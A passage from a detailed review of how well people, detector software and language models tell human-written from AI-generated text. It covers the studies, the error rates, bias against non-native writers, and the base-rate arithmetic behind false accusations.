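| Overlaps with text that a model wrote from the same opening | 53.1% |
| Colours from GLTR's measurements | 57.3% |
| Similar phrases from known human and generated texts | 61.5% |

The best result came from Koike and colleagues' own tool, ExaGPT. It divides a text into phrases and, for each one, shows the ten most similar phrases in a collection, labelled human or generated. Specialists using ExaGPT correctly judged whether a detector was right in 59 of 96 cases, compared with 55 for GLTR. Random guessing would get between 39 and 57 right about 95% of the time, so ExaGPT's score is just above that range and GLTR's is within it. Even specialists could hardly tell a detector's correct verdicts from its mistakes.

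*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested whether explanations help people predict what a detector will do. The 36 participants, all with a computing background, saw a detector's decisions on some texts and predicted its decisions on others. They then saw explanations of the first set of decisions and predicted the second set again.

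Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% among participants who saw explanations from LIME, a method that lists the ten words with the most influence on a decision. The two other methods made no significant difference, yet LIME's users rated their explanations more useful than the other users rated theirs. Running LIME again on the same text also often gave different words. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing such explanations to untrained users.

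These participants predicted the detector's answers, not who wrote the texts, so the experiment doesn't directly measure detection skill. But it shows that people can't reliably judge whether an explanation has helped them, so user ratings are poor evidence that a tool works.

### Hints that push readers the wrong way

The largest test of explanations is in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers used Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one from a summary, with instructions to sound like a real Reddit user and avoid emojis, lists of three and too many em dashes. Readers saw one post at a time, each 50 to 250 words long, with hints that began "Look for" but didn't say whether AI had written the post.

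In the first stage, three leading language models wrote the hints, and 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, recognising 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the generated ones.

The researchers identified the wording of the hints as a likely reason. One generated post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint could accurately describe this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests AI, or as informal and emotional language, which suggests a person. Readers caught 65.3% of generated posts when the hints pointed towards AI and 37.3% when they pointed towards a human. Hints that misled readers about generated posts more often mentioned colloquial idioms or emotional expressions, while hints that helped more often mentioned balanced structure, broad framing or hedging.

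Human posts had misleading hints too. Mentions of rhetorical questions and technical terms went with wrong answers, and mentions of grammatical slips and loosely connected sentences with right ones. (GPT-5.4, which had also written some of the hints, sorted them by direction, and posts that attracted AI-type hints may have been easier to recognise anyway, so the 28-point difference may overstate the effect of wording.)

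Shu and colleagues then used the volunteers' judgements to train a program that predicts how a person will answer after reading a post and hint. They used this program to train a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that lead people to the right answer. In the final experiment, they randomly assigned 1,277 people to one of seven conditions. The percentages are estimates adjusted for differences between readers and posts.

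| What readers saw | Human posts right | Generated posts right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post only | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Hints from Qwen without further training | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| The same, with examples of good and bad hints in the prompt | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Hints trained on which ones people preferred | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Hints from a model trained to label posts correctly | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
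| Hints trained on a language model's simulated answers | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Hints trained on people's actual answers | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

Ordinary hints mostly made readers better at recognising human posts, and none raised their accuracy on generated posts above 50%. Training on people's preferences produced hints that participants chose over untrained ones 62.2% of the time, but it hardly helped them judge whether a post was human or generated.

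The hints trained on people's actual answers clearly worked, but perhaps largely by signalling which answer to give rather than by teaching readers to notice things. For generated posts, 81.4% of these hints pointed towards AI. If only the direction of a hint mattered, readers should have caught about 60% of generated posts, based on the first-stage figures (0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3%). They caught 60.8%. The same method also helped people guess a US politician's party from a speech, a task that requires quite different knowledge.

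Readers' accuracy did not rise detectably as they judged more posts, and the experiment didn't test them afterwards without hints. The model trained to label posts was right 85.6% of the time on its own, so readers using its hints missed much of what it could detect. The groups ranged from 38 to 350 people, and the website did not run all the conditions at the same time, but the gap between the best hints and the rest is too large for chance to explain.

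Readers' willingness to follow a hint fits a broader pattern called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people miss problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they also act on its incorrect advice. The strength of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Labels can also affect which text people prefer. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people preferred passages labelled "Human Generated" even when the label was wrong.

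This affects anyone who asks a chatbot what to look for in a suspicious text. With first-stage hints from GPT-5.4, Shu and colleagues' volunteers caught 37% of the posts that the same model had written. They caught 42% with hints from Claude Opus 4.5 and 47% with hints from Gemini 3.1. In the later experiment, people who saw no hints caught about 45%.

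## Machine detectors and how readers compare with them

In the hint experiment by Shu and colleagues, people with the best hints were right about 64% of the time, while a model trained to label the same posts was right nearly 86% of the time. Whether a person's judgment is still useful depends on the detector, the kind of text and whether somebody has reworked it since a model wrote it.

### Measuring surprise

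GLTR shows a reader how predictable each word was, and perplexity detectors turn the same information into one number. If the detection model gave a word probability p, the word's surprise is −log₂ p bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise. If every word in a text had a one-in-eight chance, the average surprise is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. The detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a chosen cut-off.

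*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) explains the reasoning behind DetectGPT, an early detector of this family. GPT-3 should assign a high probability to text it wrote, but not to text a person wrote. In tests with several models, DetectGPT told the two apart in more than 95% of cases. But some human writing is predictable, and an odd prompt can make generated text look improbable.

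Newer detectors therefore compare the surprise of each word with the expected surprise at that point, which is the average over the detection model's predictions. Suppose a sentence begins "She took the bread out of the", and the model assigns a probability of 80% to "oven" and 1% to each of twenty other words. The expected surprise is 1.6 bits. "Oven" carries 0.3 bits, which is 1.3 below that, while a 1% word such as "car" carries 6.6 bits, which is 5 above it. If a sentence instead begins "My favourite word is" and a hundred words have a probability of 1% each, any of them carries 6.6 bits. The expected surprise is also 6.6 bits, so the writer's choice is no evidence either way.

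Over a long human text, surprise and expectation roughly balance, because detection models learn their probabilities from human writing. Generated text tends to fall short of expectation, because the program that wrote it picks words like "oven" more consistently than people do. Fast-DetectGPT, the successor to DetectGPT, measures the shortfall as

d = (E − S) / σ,

where S is the total surprise of the words in the text, E is the total that the model expected, and σ is the standard deviation S would have if the model had drawn the words itself. A high d points to a machine. Binoculars uses the ratio S/E and brings in a second, closely related model to work out the expectation. Its ratio is close to 1 for most human text and lower for generated text. Both methods cope better than plain perplexity with a story about a beekeeper in sailors' slang, because strange words raise the expected surprise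 of what follows as well as the actual surprise.

These methods need no training examples, only a cut-off, but the best cut-off varies a lot between kinds of text. *READER* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 detectors on 9,600 texts, half of them human, from sources such as Reddit debates, restaurant reviews and scientific papers. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were each right about 72% of the time with the best single cut-off for all texts, and about 85% with the best cut-off for each source. The researchers chose all these cut-offs using the correct answers, so ordinary users would do worse. With a smaller detection model, accuracy at the single cut-off fell from about 72% to about 61%.

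### Learning from labelled examples

Developers can also train a neural network as a classifier. They give it many texts labelled "human" or "generated" and adjust it until its scores separate the two. Nobody specifies what to look for, so the network can use any regularity, from word choice to the way paragraphs end. Pangram works like this. Its developers also search for human texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it on them, a technique called hard-negative mining. They say this pushes false alarms towards zero.

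According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, and Pangram does not use perplexity. GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text.

A classifier can fail badly on text unlike its training examples. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* describes a classifier trained on text that GPT-2 wrote by choosing each word from the 40 most likely. The classifier was right 90% of the time on more text of that kind and 44% of the time when GPT-2 could choose any word. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a free classifier trained on GPT-2's output. At every fixed cut-off they tried, it labelled roughly 90% or more of human passages as generated.

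### Asking a language model

A third option is to ask a chatbot. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* did this when people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and many observers mocked the magazine for it. (The author came out of the affair cleared of misconduct.)

Earlier experiments supported the critics. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guide they had compiled from their readers' clues. At its best, it caught 78% of generated articles but also flagged 10.7% of human-written ones, and caught only one of the 30 humanized articles. Su and colleagues tested five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their accuracy ranged from 53% to 73%.

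The newest models are much better at telling who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on the same 860 documents, without web access or other tools. The table shows how often some of them correctly labelled who wrote the prose, averaged over four kinds of document.

| Model | Who wrote the prose |
|---|---|
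| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model, 2026) | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts in a larger set of about 36,000 documents. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which makes the finding that general-purpose models have caught up with Pangram more credible.

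Most of the documents were public, so the models might have been trained on them. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also used 1,000 news articles from after the models' release. The models' labels matched Pangram's on 93% to 98% of these, but the models flagged as AI-generated between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so either the models or Pangram could have been wrong.

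The same models can also judge whether a person or an AI came up with a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. Fable 5.2 was right 97% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did well overall, but it identified AI's ideas in only 62% of the texts where a person had rewritten those ideas in their own words.

### What detectors leave unchecked

None of these methods checks whether a text is true. A perplexity detector gives a common falsehood a low score because it is predictable. A trained classifier learns from examples labeled only by who wrote them, so contradictions affect its score only if they were more frequent in either the human or the AI examples. Both kinds of detector will score two essays almost identically if the only difference is that one cites an article that does not exist. Language models can identify a contradiction and quote it, but the ones in Desai and colleagues'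 tests could not look up references.

A detector's percentage is also easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a hypothetical instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". That could mean a 98% probability that a model wrote the essay, a 98% probability that the student used AI at some stage, or that 98% of the text resembles AI writing. The article also distinguishes classifying a text as machine-like, which is all detectors attempt, from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions.

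Detectors and test sets can differ in what they count as AI text. Some of the test documents that Desai and colleagues used were human texts that a model had lightly polished, changing no more than about 2% of the words in half of them. The test sets count these texts as AI prose, but Pangram reports AI assistance only when the editing passes a certain threshold, so Desai and colleagues left Pangram's results on edited text out of the comparison.

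### Results by length and kind of text

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a version of each with the same substance and similar length. Each cell of the table gives figures for Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, in that order. The last column gives each detector's result for the model whose text it missed most often.

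| Kind of text | Average words | Human texts wrongly flagged | Generated texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5%, 2.4%, 1.7% | 0.5%, 5.0%, 1.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8%, 1.0%, 2.2% | 2.0%, 7.0%, 4.5% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0%, 0.5%, 0% | 1.0%, 4.5%, 2.1% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1%, 1.0%, 0.3% | 0.3%, 1.7%, 1.0% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0%, 0%, 0.1% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0%, 0.5%, 0.3% | 0%, 3.2%, 0.6% |

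All three detectors made more mistakes on reviews than on résumés, and the main reason is probably that reviews are shorter. The table makes the detectors look better than they would in ordinary use, because Jabarian and Imas picked the best cut-off for each detector and each kind of text after seeing the results. For Pangram, the best cut-offs were a score of 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, which no ordinary user would think to choose.

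With the same cut-off of 0.5 for every detector, Pangram flagged no human texts and missed 1% to 3% of the generated ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human texts and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of generated ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human texts but missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's. A detector can therefore rank texts very well and still misclassify many of them at a fixed cut-off.

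On passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of any kind of human text as AI-generated. It missed few or none of the generated texts, except for short news items, where it missed up to 22%. That figure seems to come from two misses among about nine passages. GPTZero did worse, missing up to a fifth of very short generated restaurant reviews.

Epoch AI's July 2026 test used newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and passages of about 500 words. It included 495 human-written passages by 99 established authors, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Of the 297 passages the models wrote from a simple request, Pangram missed none, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one.

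No false alarms in 495 passages is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The passages were by well-known writers, and a detector may perform differently on a hurried student's writing.

### Imitation, editing and rewriting

In Epoch AI's test, the detectors did much worse when the models imitated a particular author's style. Pangram missed 10% of these passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The miss rates were 25%, 24% and 29% in scientific writing, compared with 1% to 5% in fiction. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

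Software that rewrites generated text to make it look human has affected detectors very differently across studies. When Jabarian and Imas ran generated passages through one such tool, Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used a different tool on research abstracts, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the results. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their original meaning. A detector that resists one tool may therefore fail against another, and the makers of detectors and rewriting tools both update their products.

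Karr and colleagues also studied more modest uses of AI. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts without showing it the rest of each paper.

| Abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, after Gemini improved the prose | 64% | 38% |
| Originals from 2023 to 2025 | 15% | 9% |
| The same, after Gemini improved the prose | 80% | 49% |

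The flags on recent originals are probably not all mistakes. The same detectors flagged no older abstracts, and Kobak and colleagues estimated from vocabulary that at least 13% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 had been processed with a language model. But Pangram flagged 27% of recent abstracts in theology and 2% in chemistry, and nobody knows how much of that gap is due to AI use.

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest users of AI editing face a greater risk of sanctions than cheats who disguise their text. Their results support this, but their editing prompt asked for a general rewrite, which some institutions would not allow.

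Perplexity methods can even score AI text as more human than text written by people. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared human-written federal texts with AI rewrites of the same material. Given one random text of each kind, a working detector should usually give the AI text the more machine-like score. On rewrites by 2026 models, Binoculars did this only 37% of the time and Fast-DetectGPT 39%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another detector in the study reached 86%, so the rewrites still contained usable evidence of AI writing.

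### Readers and detectors on the same texts

The fairest comparisons give people and software the same texts. Russell and colleagues ran several detectors on the 300 articles that their five experienced readers had judged. The table shows the share of generated articles that each judge caught and the share of human-written articles it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | GPT-4o | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanized | All generated articles | Human articles flagged |
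|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five readers | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 99.3% | 0% |
| One experienced reader, on average | 92.7% | 79.3% | 74.0% | 86.9% | 5.6% |
| Pangram, best mode | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 99.3% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 86.7% | 23.3% | 80.0% | 7.2% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 73.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% | 1.3% |

(For GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT, the paper's results for the five batches average 84% and 72.7%, which is lower than the overall figures it reports.)

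The panel's vote and Pangram caught equally many generated articles. The vote raised no false alarms and Pangram raised four in 150, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A single experienced reader was, on average, clearly worse than Pangram. Compared with GPTZero, the average reader caught about as many generated articles but wrongly flagged about eight times as many human ones. The often-quoted result that people beat most detectors therefore applies to panels, not individual readers.

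The o1-Pro articles are a useful test of how well people and software detect text from a new kind of model, because OpenAI released o1-Pro during the study. All the readers except Reader 3 did well on these articles, and Pangram detected every one.

The judges differed most on humanized articles, where the readers' vote still caught all 30 and Binoculars caught only two. Binoculars relies on a perplexity score alone, while people could use other evidence. Much of the readers' advantage disappears against trained classifiers, since Pangram missed only one article.

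Ordinary readers do much worse against machine detectors. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova and colleagues ran two automatic tools on the texts that their 214 participants had judged. The tools were right 88% of the time and the people about 59%. The researchers see this as a reason to combine people with tools. However, if the people's mistakes were unrelated to the tool's, the tool would be right in about five out of six disagreements, so a typical reader who overruled it would usually be wrong.

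A German study by Fiedler and Döpke found no statistically significant difference between 63 lecturers and machine detectors. Ramos reports in his review that both did only slightly better than chance. According to Longterm Wiki's *Research shows humans near random chance*, the excerpts were 200 to 300 words long and resembled passages from German theses. Fewer than 20% of the lecturers recognised AI text written at a professional level.

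Short, formal passages in German were probably harder for the software than American magazine articles in English. The study also came out in June 2025, before the latest detectors. Its result still matters to a university that relies on an older tool, or on one its makers tested mainly in English.

### Why text that fools people can be easy for software

People and software also tend to fail on different texts. The clearest demonstration is *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, which varied only the rule GPT-2 used to choose its words. The passages were up to 192 tokens long, and each began with one word from a human text. University students who had gone through ten examples judged the passages, and so did classifiers trained separately for each rule.

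| How GPT-2 chose each word | Classifier right | Students right |
|---|---|---|
| From the 40 likeliest words | 88% | 64% |
| From the likeliest words that together have a 96% chance | 81% | 77% |
| From all words | 79% | 71% |

The sampling rule whose text was hardest for students to detect was the easiest for the classifier, because of how the rules treat unlikely words. A model that can choose from its whole vocabulary will occasionally pick a very strange word and have to continue from it, which often produces an odd phrase or a contradiction that people notice. Limiting the model to the 40 most likely words at each step prevents most of these errors, so the text reads smoothly.

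The same limit makes common words appear too often. At the start of a passage, the 500 most common words took up as much as 80% of the probability under the 40-word rule, compared with at least 1,100 words for the same share under the other rules and in human writing. Readers can't notice this difference, but a program can measure it by counting words. When the passages had no human opening word, the classifier needed only 16 tokens, about a sentence, to be right more than 80% of the time on text from the 40-word rule.

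The size of the effect on people is uncertain because the students made fewer than a hundred judgements of each kind of generated text. Their skill also varied, with the best reaching 85% accuracy or more. GPT-2 was a base model, so its text had more mistakes and a less recognisable style than a modern chatbot's.

Conversely, rewritten text may use enough unusual words that a perplexity detector classifies it as human, while a reader finds those same words odd. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study objected to a description of wheat that "stores" a lineage, but a perplexity detector would probably treat that verb as evidence of human writing.

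### Large piles, short texts and reasons

Software can check far more text than people can, and for less money. Russell and colleagues paid readers $2 an article, which came to about $15 to $30 an hour. At that pace, a panel of five would need roughly 10 to 20 hours of combined work to read a class set of 30 essays. Five readers cost about $14 per article, while Jabarian and Imas put the average price of checking a passage in 2025 at 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.2 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. Russell and colleagues accept that automatic detection is the only practical option for tasks such as moderating a forum.

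Asking a language model may now be even cheaper. Desai and colleagues calculate that checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. However, their Pangram price per word is about ten times the one implied by Jabarian and Imas's figures. At that earlier rate, Pangram would cost about $40.

Software also does better than people on short texts. Good classifiers are right most of the time on passages of under 50 words, while untrained people are usually close to chance even with about 100 words. Wang and colleagues' specialist was right only half the time on Arabic tweets. Perplexity methods are less accurate on short texts than on long ones, as Su and colleagues found for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Their own small model, trained to write out reasons before its verdict, was right more than 90% of the time even on passages under 150 tokens.

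People used to have a clear advantage over machine detectors because they could give reasons. A teacher can discuss a reader's objection to a quotation with the student, which a score alone doesn't allow. Language models now give reasons too, with quotations from the text. Desai and colleagues found that different models mostly cite the same evidence for a given text and interpret it in the same way, and that the models' reasons match earlier findings about AI writing.

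A detector's explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong. In an example from Su and colleagues, a person had written a five-sentence story about a man named Dallas who goes on holiday to Florida, swims and goes fishing. Su and colleagues' model classified it as human-written, citing the simple sentences and the use of "laid" for "lay". GPT-5.2 classified it as AI-generated, citing the same simple sentences and the lack of personal detail. Readers can tell which explanation to believe only because they know who wrote the story, and a teacher judging a real essay doesn't know that.

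A model's reasons for a verdict can also be unsound. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it argued this way about AI-written prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy in judging the prose dropped from 80% to 35%. But changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most four of its verdicts, so the date seldom decided them.

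### Writers using a second language

The best-known complaint about detectors is that they discriminate against people who write in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

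The likely cause is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People who know fewer words and constructions use common ones more often, so their writing is easier to predict. Liang and colleagues tested this by changing the vocabulary. When ChatGPT made the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average share of flagged essays fell from 61% to 12%, even though a machine had now altered the text. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

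The pattern also appeared outside language tests. Among 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, all submitted before ChatGPT's release, abstracts from countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores.

The 61% figure comes from seven detectors from early 2023, most of them built on GPT-2, and 91 essays from one Chinese website, so it isn't a sound estimate for a current tool. Pangram does not use perplexity, so it should not have the same fault for the same reason. But that is an inference from its design, and recent tests with very low error rates do not settle the question. Epoch AI used well-known authors, Karr and colleagues did not evaluate multilingual writers, and Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their false-alarm figures because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them.

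Karr and colleagues' results also suggest that the danger may have changed. In their abstracts, long words and academic vocabulary went with higher scores, whereas in 2023 simple vocabulary caused trouble. Their analysis includes AI rewrites, so part of the link may reflect how models write. If a second-language writer now asks a chatbot to polish a paper, the detector may well flag the result. The flag would be correct about the wording, but an instructor would be wrong to conclude from it that AI wrote the whole paper.

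Detectors can also be unreliable in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81% of human passages as AI-written, and another flagged 88% of 50-word human excerpts. When the researchers set the cut-offs using human texts in Kazakh, perplexity-type detectors wrongly flagged only about 1% of new human texts but missed much of the machine text. A school could similarly test a detector on its students' older work before relying on it for new essays.

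It is unclear whether human readers share the bias. Russell and colleagues took all their human-written articles from American publications, so their readers' low rate of false alarms may not carry over to essays by language learners.

Readers may mistake English learners' writing for AI text, though this may depend on the reader. Jakesch and colleagues' untrained readers treated grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, which would count against learners who make them. Experienced readers tend to treat small mistakes as a sign of a human writer, which would protect those learners. But when experienced readers mistook a person's writing for AI, it was often because of words such as "crucial", which careful learners may use a lot if they picked up formal English from textbooks.

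## Reaching a verdict: base rates, combined evidence and false accusations

A person may still have written a text that a reader or detector flags as AI-generated. How likely that is depends on how often the reader or detector is wrong and on the base rate, the share of generated texts among all those being judged. Nobody can learn the base rate by reading one text.

### From a flag to a probability

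Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays and a model wrote 100 of them, so the base rate is 10%. Russell and colleagues' experienced readers caught 92.7% of generated texts and wrongly flagged 4.0% of human ones. A reader with those rates would flag about 93 of the generated essays and 36 of the 900 human ones, so 72% of the flagged essays would be generated. Untrained readers caught 56.7% of generated texts and wrongly flagged 51.7% of human ones. A reader with those rates would flag about 57 generated essays and 465 human ones, so about 11% of the flagged essays would be generated, compared with 10% if the teacher picked essays at random.

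If a model wrote half of the essays, the same flags are right 96% and 52% of the time.

The likelihood ratio separates the judge's skill from the base rate. It is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how many times likelier a flag is for a generated text than for a human one. It works on odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

If 10% of texts are AI-generated, the odds that a given text is AI-generated are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the reader's true positive rate divided by their false positive rate. For the experienced reader, this ratio is 92.7/4.0, or about 23, which raises the odds to 23 to 9, or 72%. For the untrained reader it is 1.1, so a flag barely changes the odds. A verdict of "human" multiplies the odds by (1 − true positive rate)/(1 − false positive rate). For the experienced reader this is 0.076,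 which cuts a 10% chance to less than 1%.

| Who flags the text | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 10% | Base rate 24% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained reader | 1.1 | 11% | 26% | 52% | 77% |
| Experienced reader, first batch | 23 | 72% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| Experienced reader, all five batches | 15.5 | 63% | 83% | 94% | 98% |

The third row is the safer guide, because the researchers chose their readers by their scores on the first batch.

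Good base rates are hard to find. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the sites best connected to other sites and 27.5% on the worst connected, such as those of small businesses. For student work, Authors Alliance's *Proving Humanity* (2026) cites College Board research in which college faculty estimated that nearly three quarters of students use AI to write papers or essays. That is an opinion about students, many of whom may have used AI for only one paper or paragraph, so 75% is a poor base rate for individual essays.

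How high the probability needs to be depends on the consequences for the writer. At 72%, more than a quarter of the flagged writers are innocent. That may be good enough for asking a student about an essay, but far from good enough for punishing the student. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes a "policy cap," a rule that Jabarian and Imas propose for institutions. The institution first decides what false positive rate it can accept, such as 0.5%, and then compares detectors at that rate.

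Even a low cap on false positives allows many mistakes when there are many texts to check. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had over 75,000 peer reviews in 2025. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, calculate that a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations there, and a rate of 3% could mean 2,250.

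### What "no false positives" allows

Russell and colleagues' panel of five flagged none of 150 human articles, but its underlying false positive rate could still be above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing no false positives in n texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would make that result less than 5% likely. The highest rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is more than about 30.

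| Test | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, Authors Guild articles | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Panel of five readers | 150 | 0 | 2% |
| Pangram, Epoch AI's passages | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Pangram 4.1, English texts in Desai and colleagues' test | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Pangram 4, web pages from before 2022 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

The first row comes from *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, for which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own old articles through five detectors. The last row comes from Visokay and colleagues.

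The panel's clean record on 150 articles is compatible with a false positive rate of 2% and also with one of 0.06%, the rate we would expect if the five readers' mistakes were unrelated. At 2%, the panel's flag has a likelihood ratio of about 50 and raises the probability that an article is AI-generated from a 10% base rate to 85%. At 0.06%, the flag raises it to 99.5%.

These limits also apply only to texts like the ones in the test. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a standard collection, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any generated text was online. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

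### When two opinions count as two

When a reader and a detector both flag an essay, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied as long as their mistakes are unrelated. If the experienced reader from the first batch is paired with a detector that catches 90% of generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, 83% of generated texts would be flagged by both, compared with 0.04% of human ones. The combined likelihood ratio is about 2,100, so at a 10% base rate, an essay flagged by both has a 99.6% probability of being generated.

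At the other extreme, the reader might respond to the same features as the detector and flag everything it flags. The reader's agreement then adds no evidence, so the probability is 91%, the same as with the detector's flag alone. About one flagged writer in 11 is innocent in this case, compared with one in 230 in the other.

The mistakes of real pairs of judges fall somewhere between independent and identical. Visokay and colleagues tested a trained classifier (the open Pangram model) and a perplexity detector (Binoculars) on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. The two detectors overlapped on 5,278 flagged pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated, so their errors on human text were nearly independent. On generated text they tended to miss the same passages, with a correlation of up to 0.27.

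Two detectors from the same company overlapped much more in the texts they missed. The commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the generated texts that the company's open model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it would "count the same evidence twice".

Nobody seems to have made the same check on readers and good text detectors, and the nearest evidence concerns photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 lay people and four AI models real and generated pictures of things such as damaged goods. The people's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', while the models mostly failed on the same pictures as each other. A reader is therefore probably a better second opinion than another program. But readers who see the detector's score first may simply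 follow it, so they should write down their verdict and reasons before anyone runs the software.

The same calculation applies when a reader and a detector disagree. Suppose the detector above flags an essay, making it 91% likely to be AI-generated. That probability falls to 43% if the experienced reader then judges the essay human-written, but only to 90% if an untrained reader does.

Few trials have tested readers working with a detector. In Weng and colleagues' study of scientific abstracts, experts did better with a tool that explained its evidence but worse with one that gave only labels. Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, had 158 students in Japan estimate what percentage of each news article a model had written. The students gave a first estimate after 30 seconds, then had two more minutes with the article, either alone or with help they had bid for. In some groups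 the help was a chat with a ChatGPT-based detector, and in others it was a chat with another student.

Students bid about 205 yen a round for the detector's help and about 100 for a fellow student's. The detector helped no more than the fellow student, and neither was more useful than rereading the article alone. On articles that GPT-4o had continued, the students' final estimates were further from the truth than if they had answered "50%" every time. The detector was only GPT-4o with a prompt asking for a percentage, so the experiment is better evidence about how much people trust such tools than about how much a good detector could help.

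### Texts with two authors

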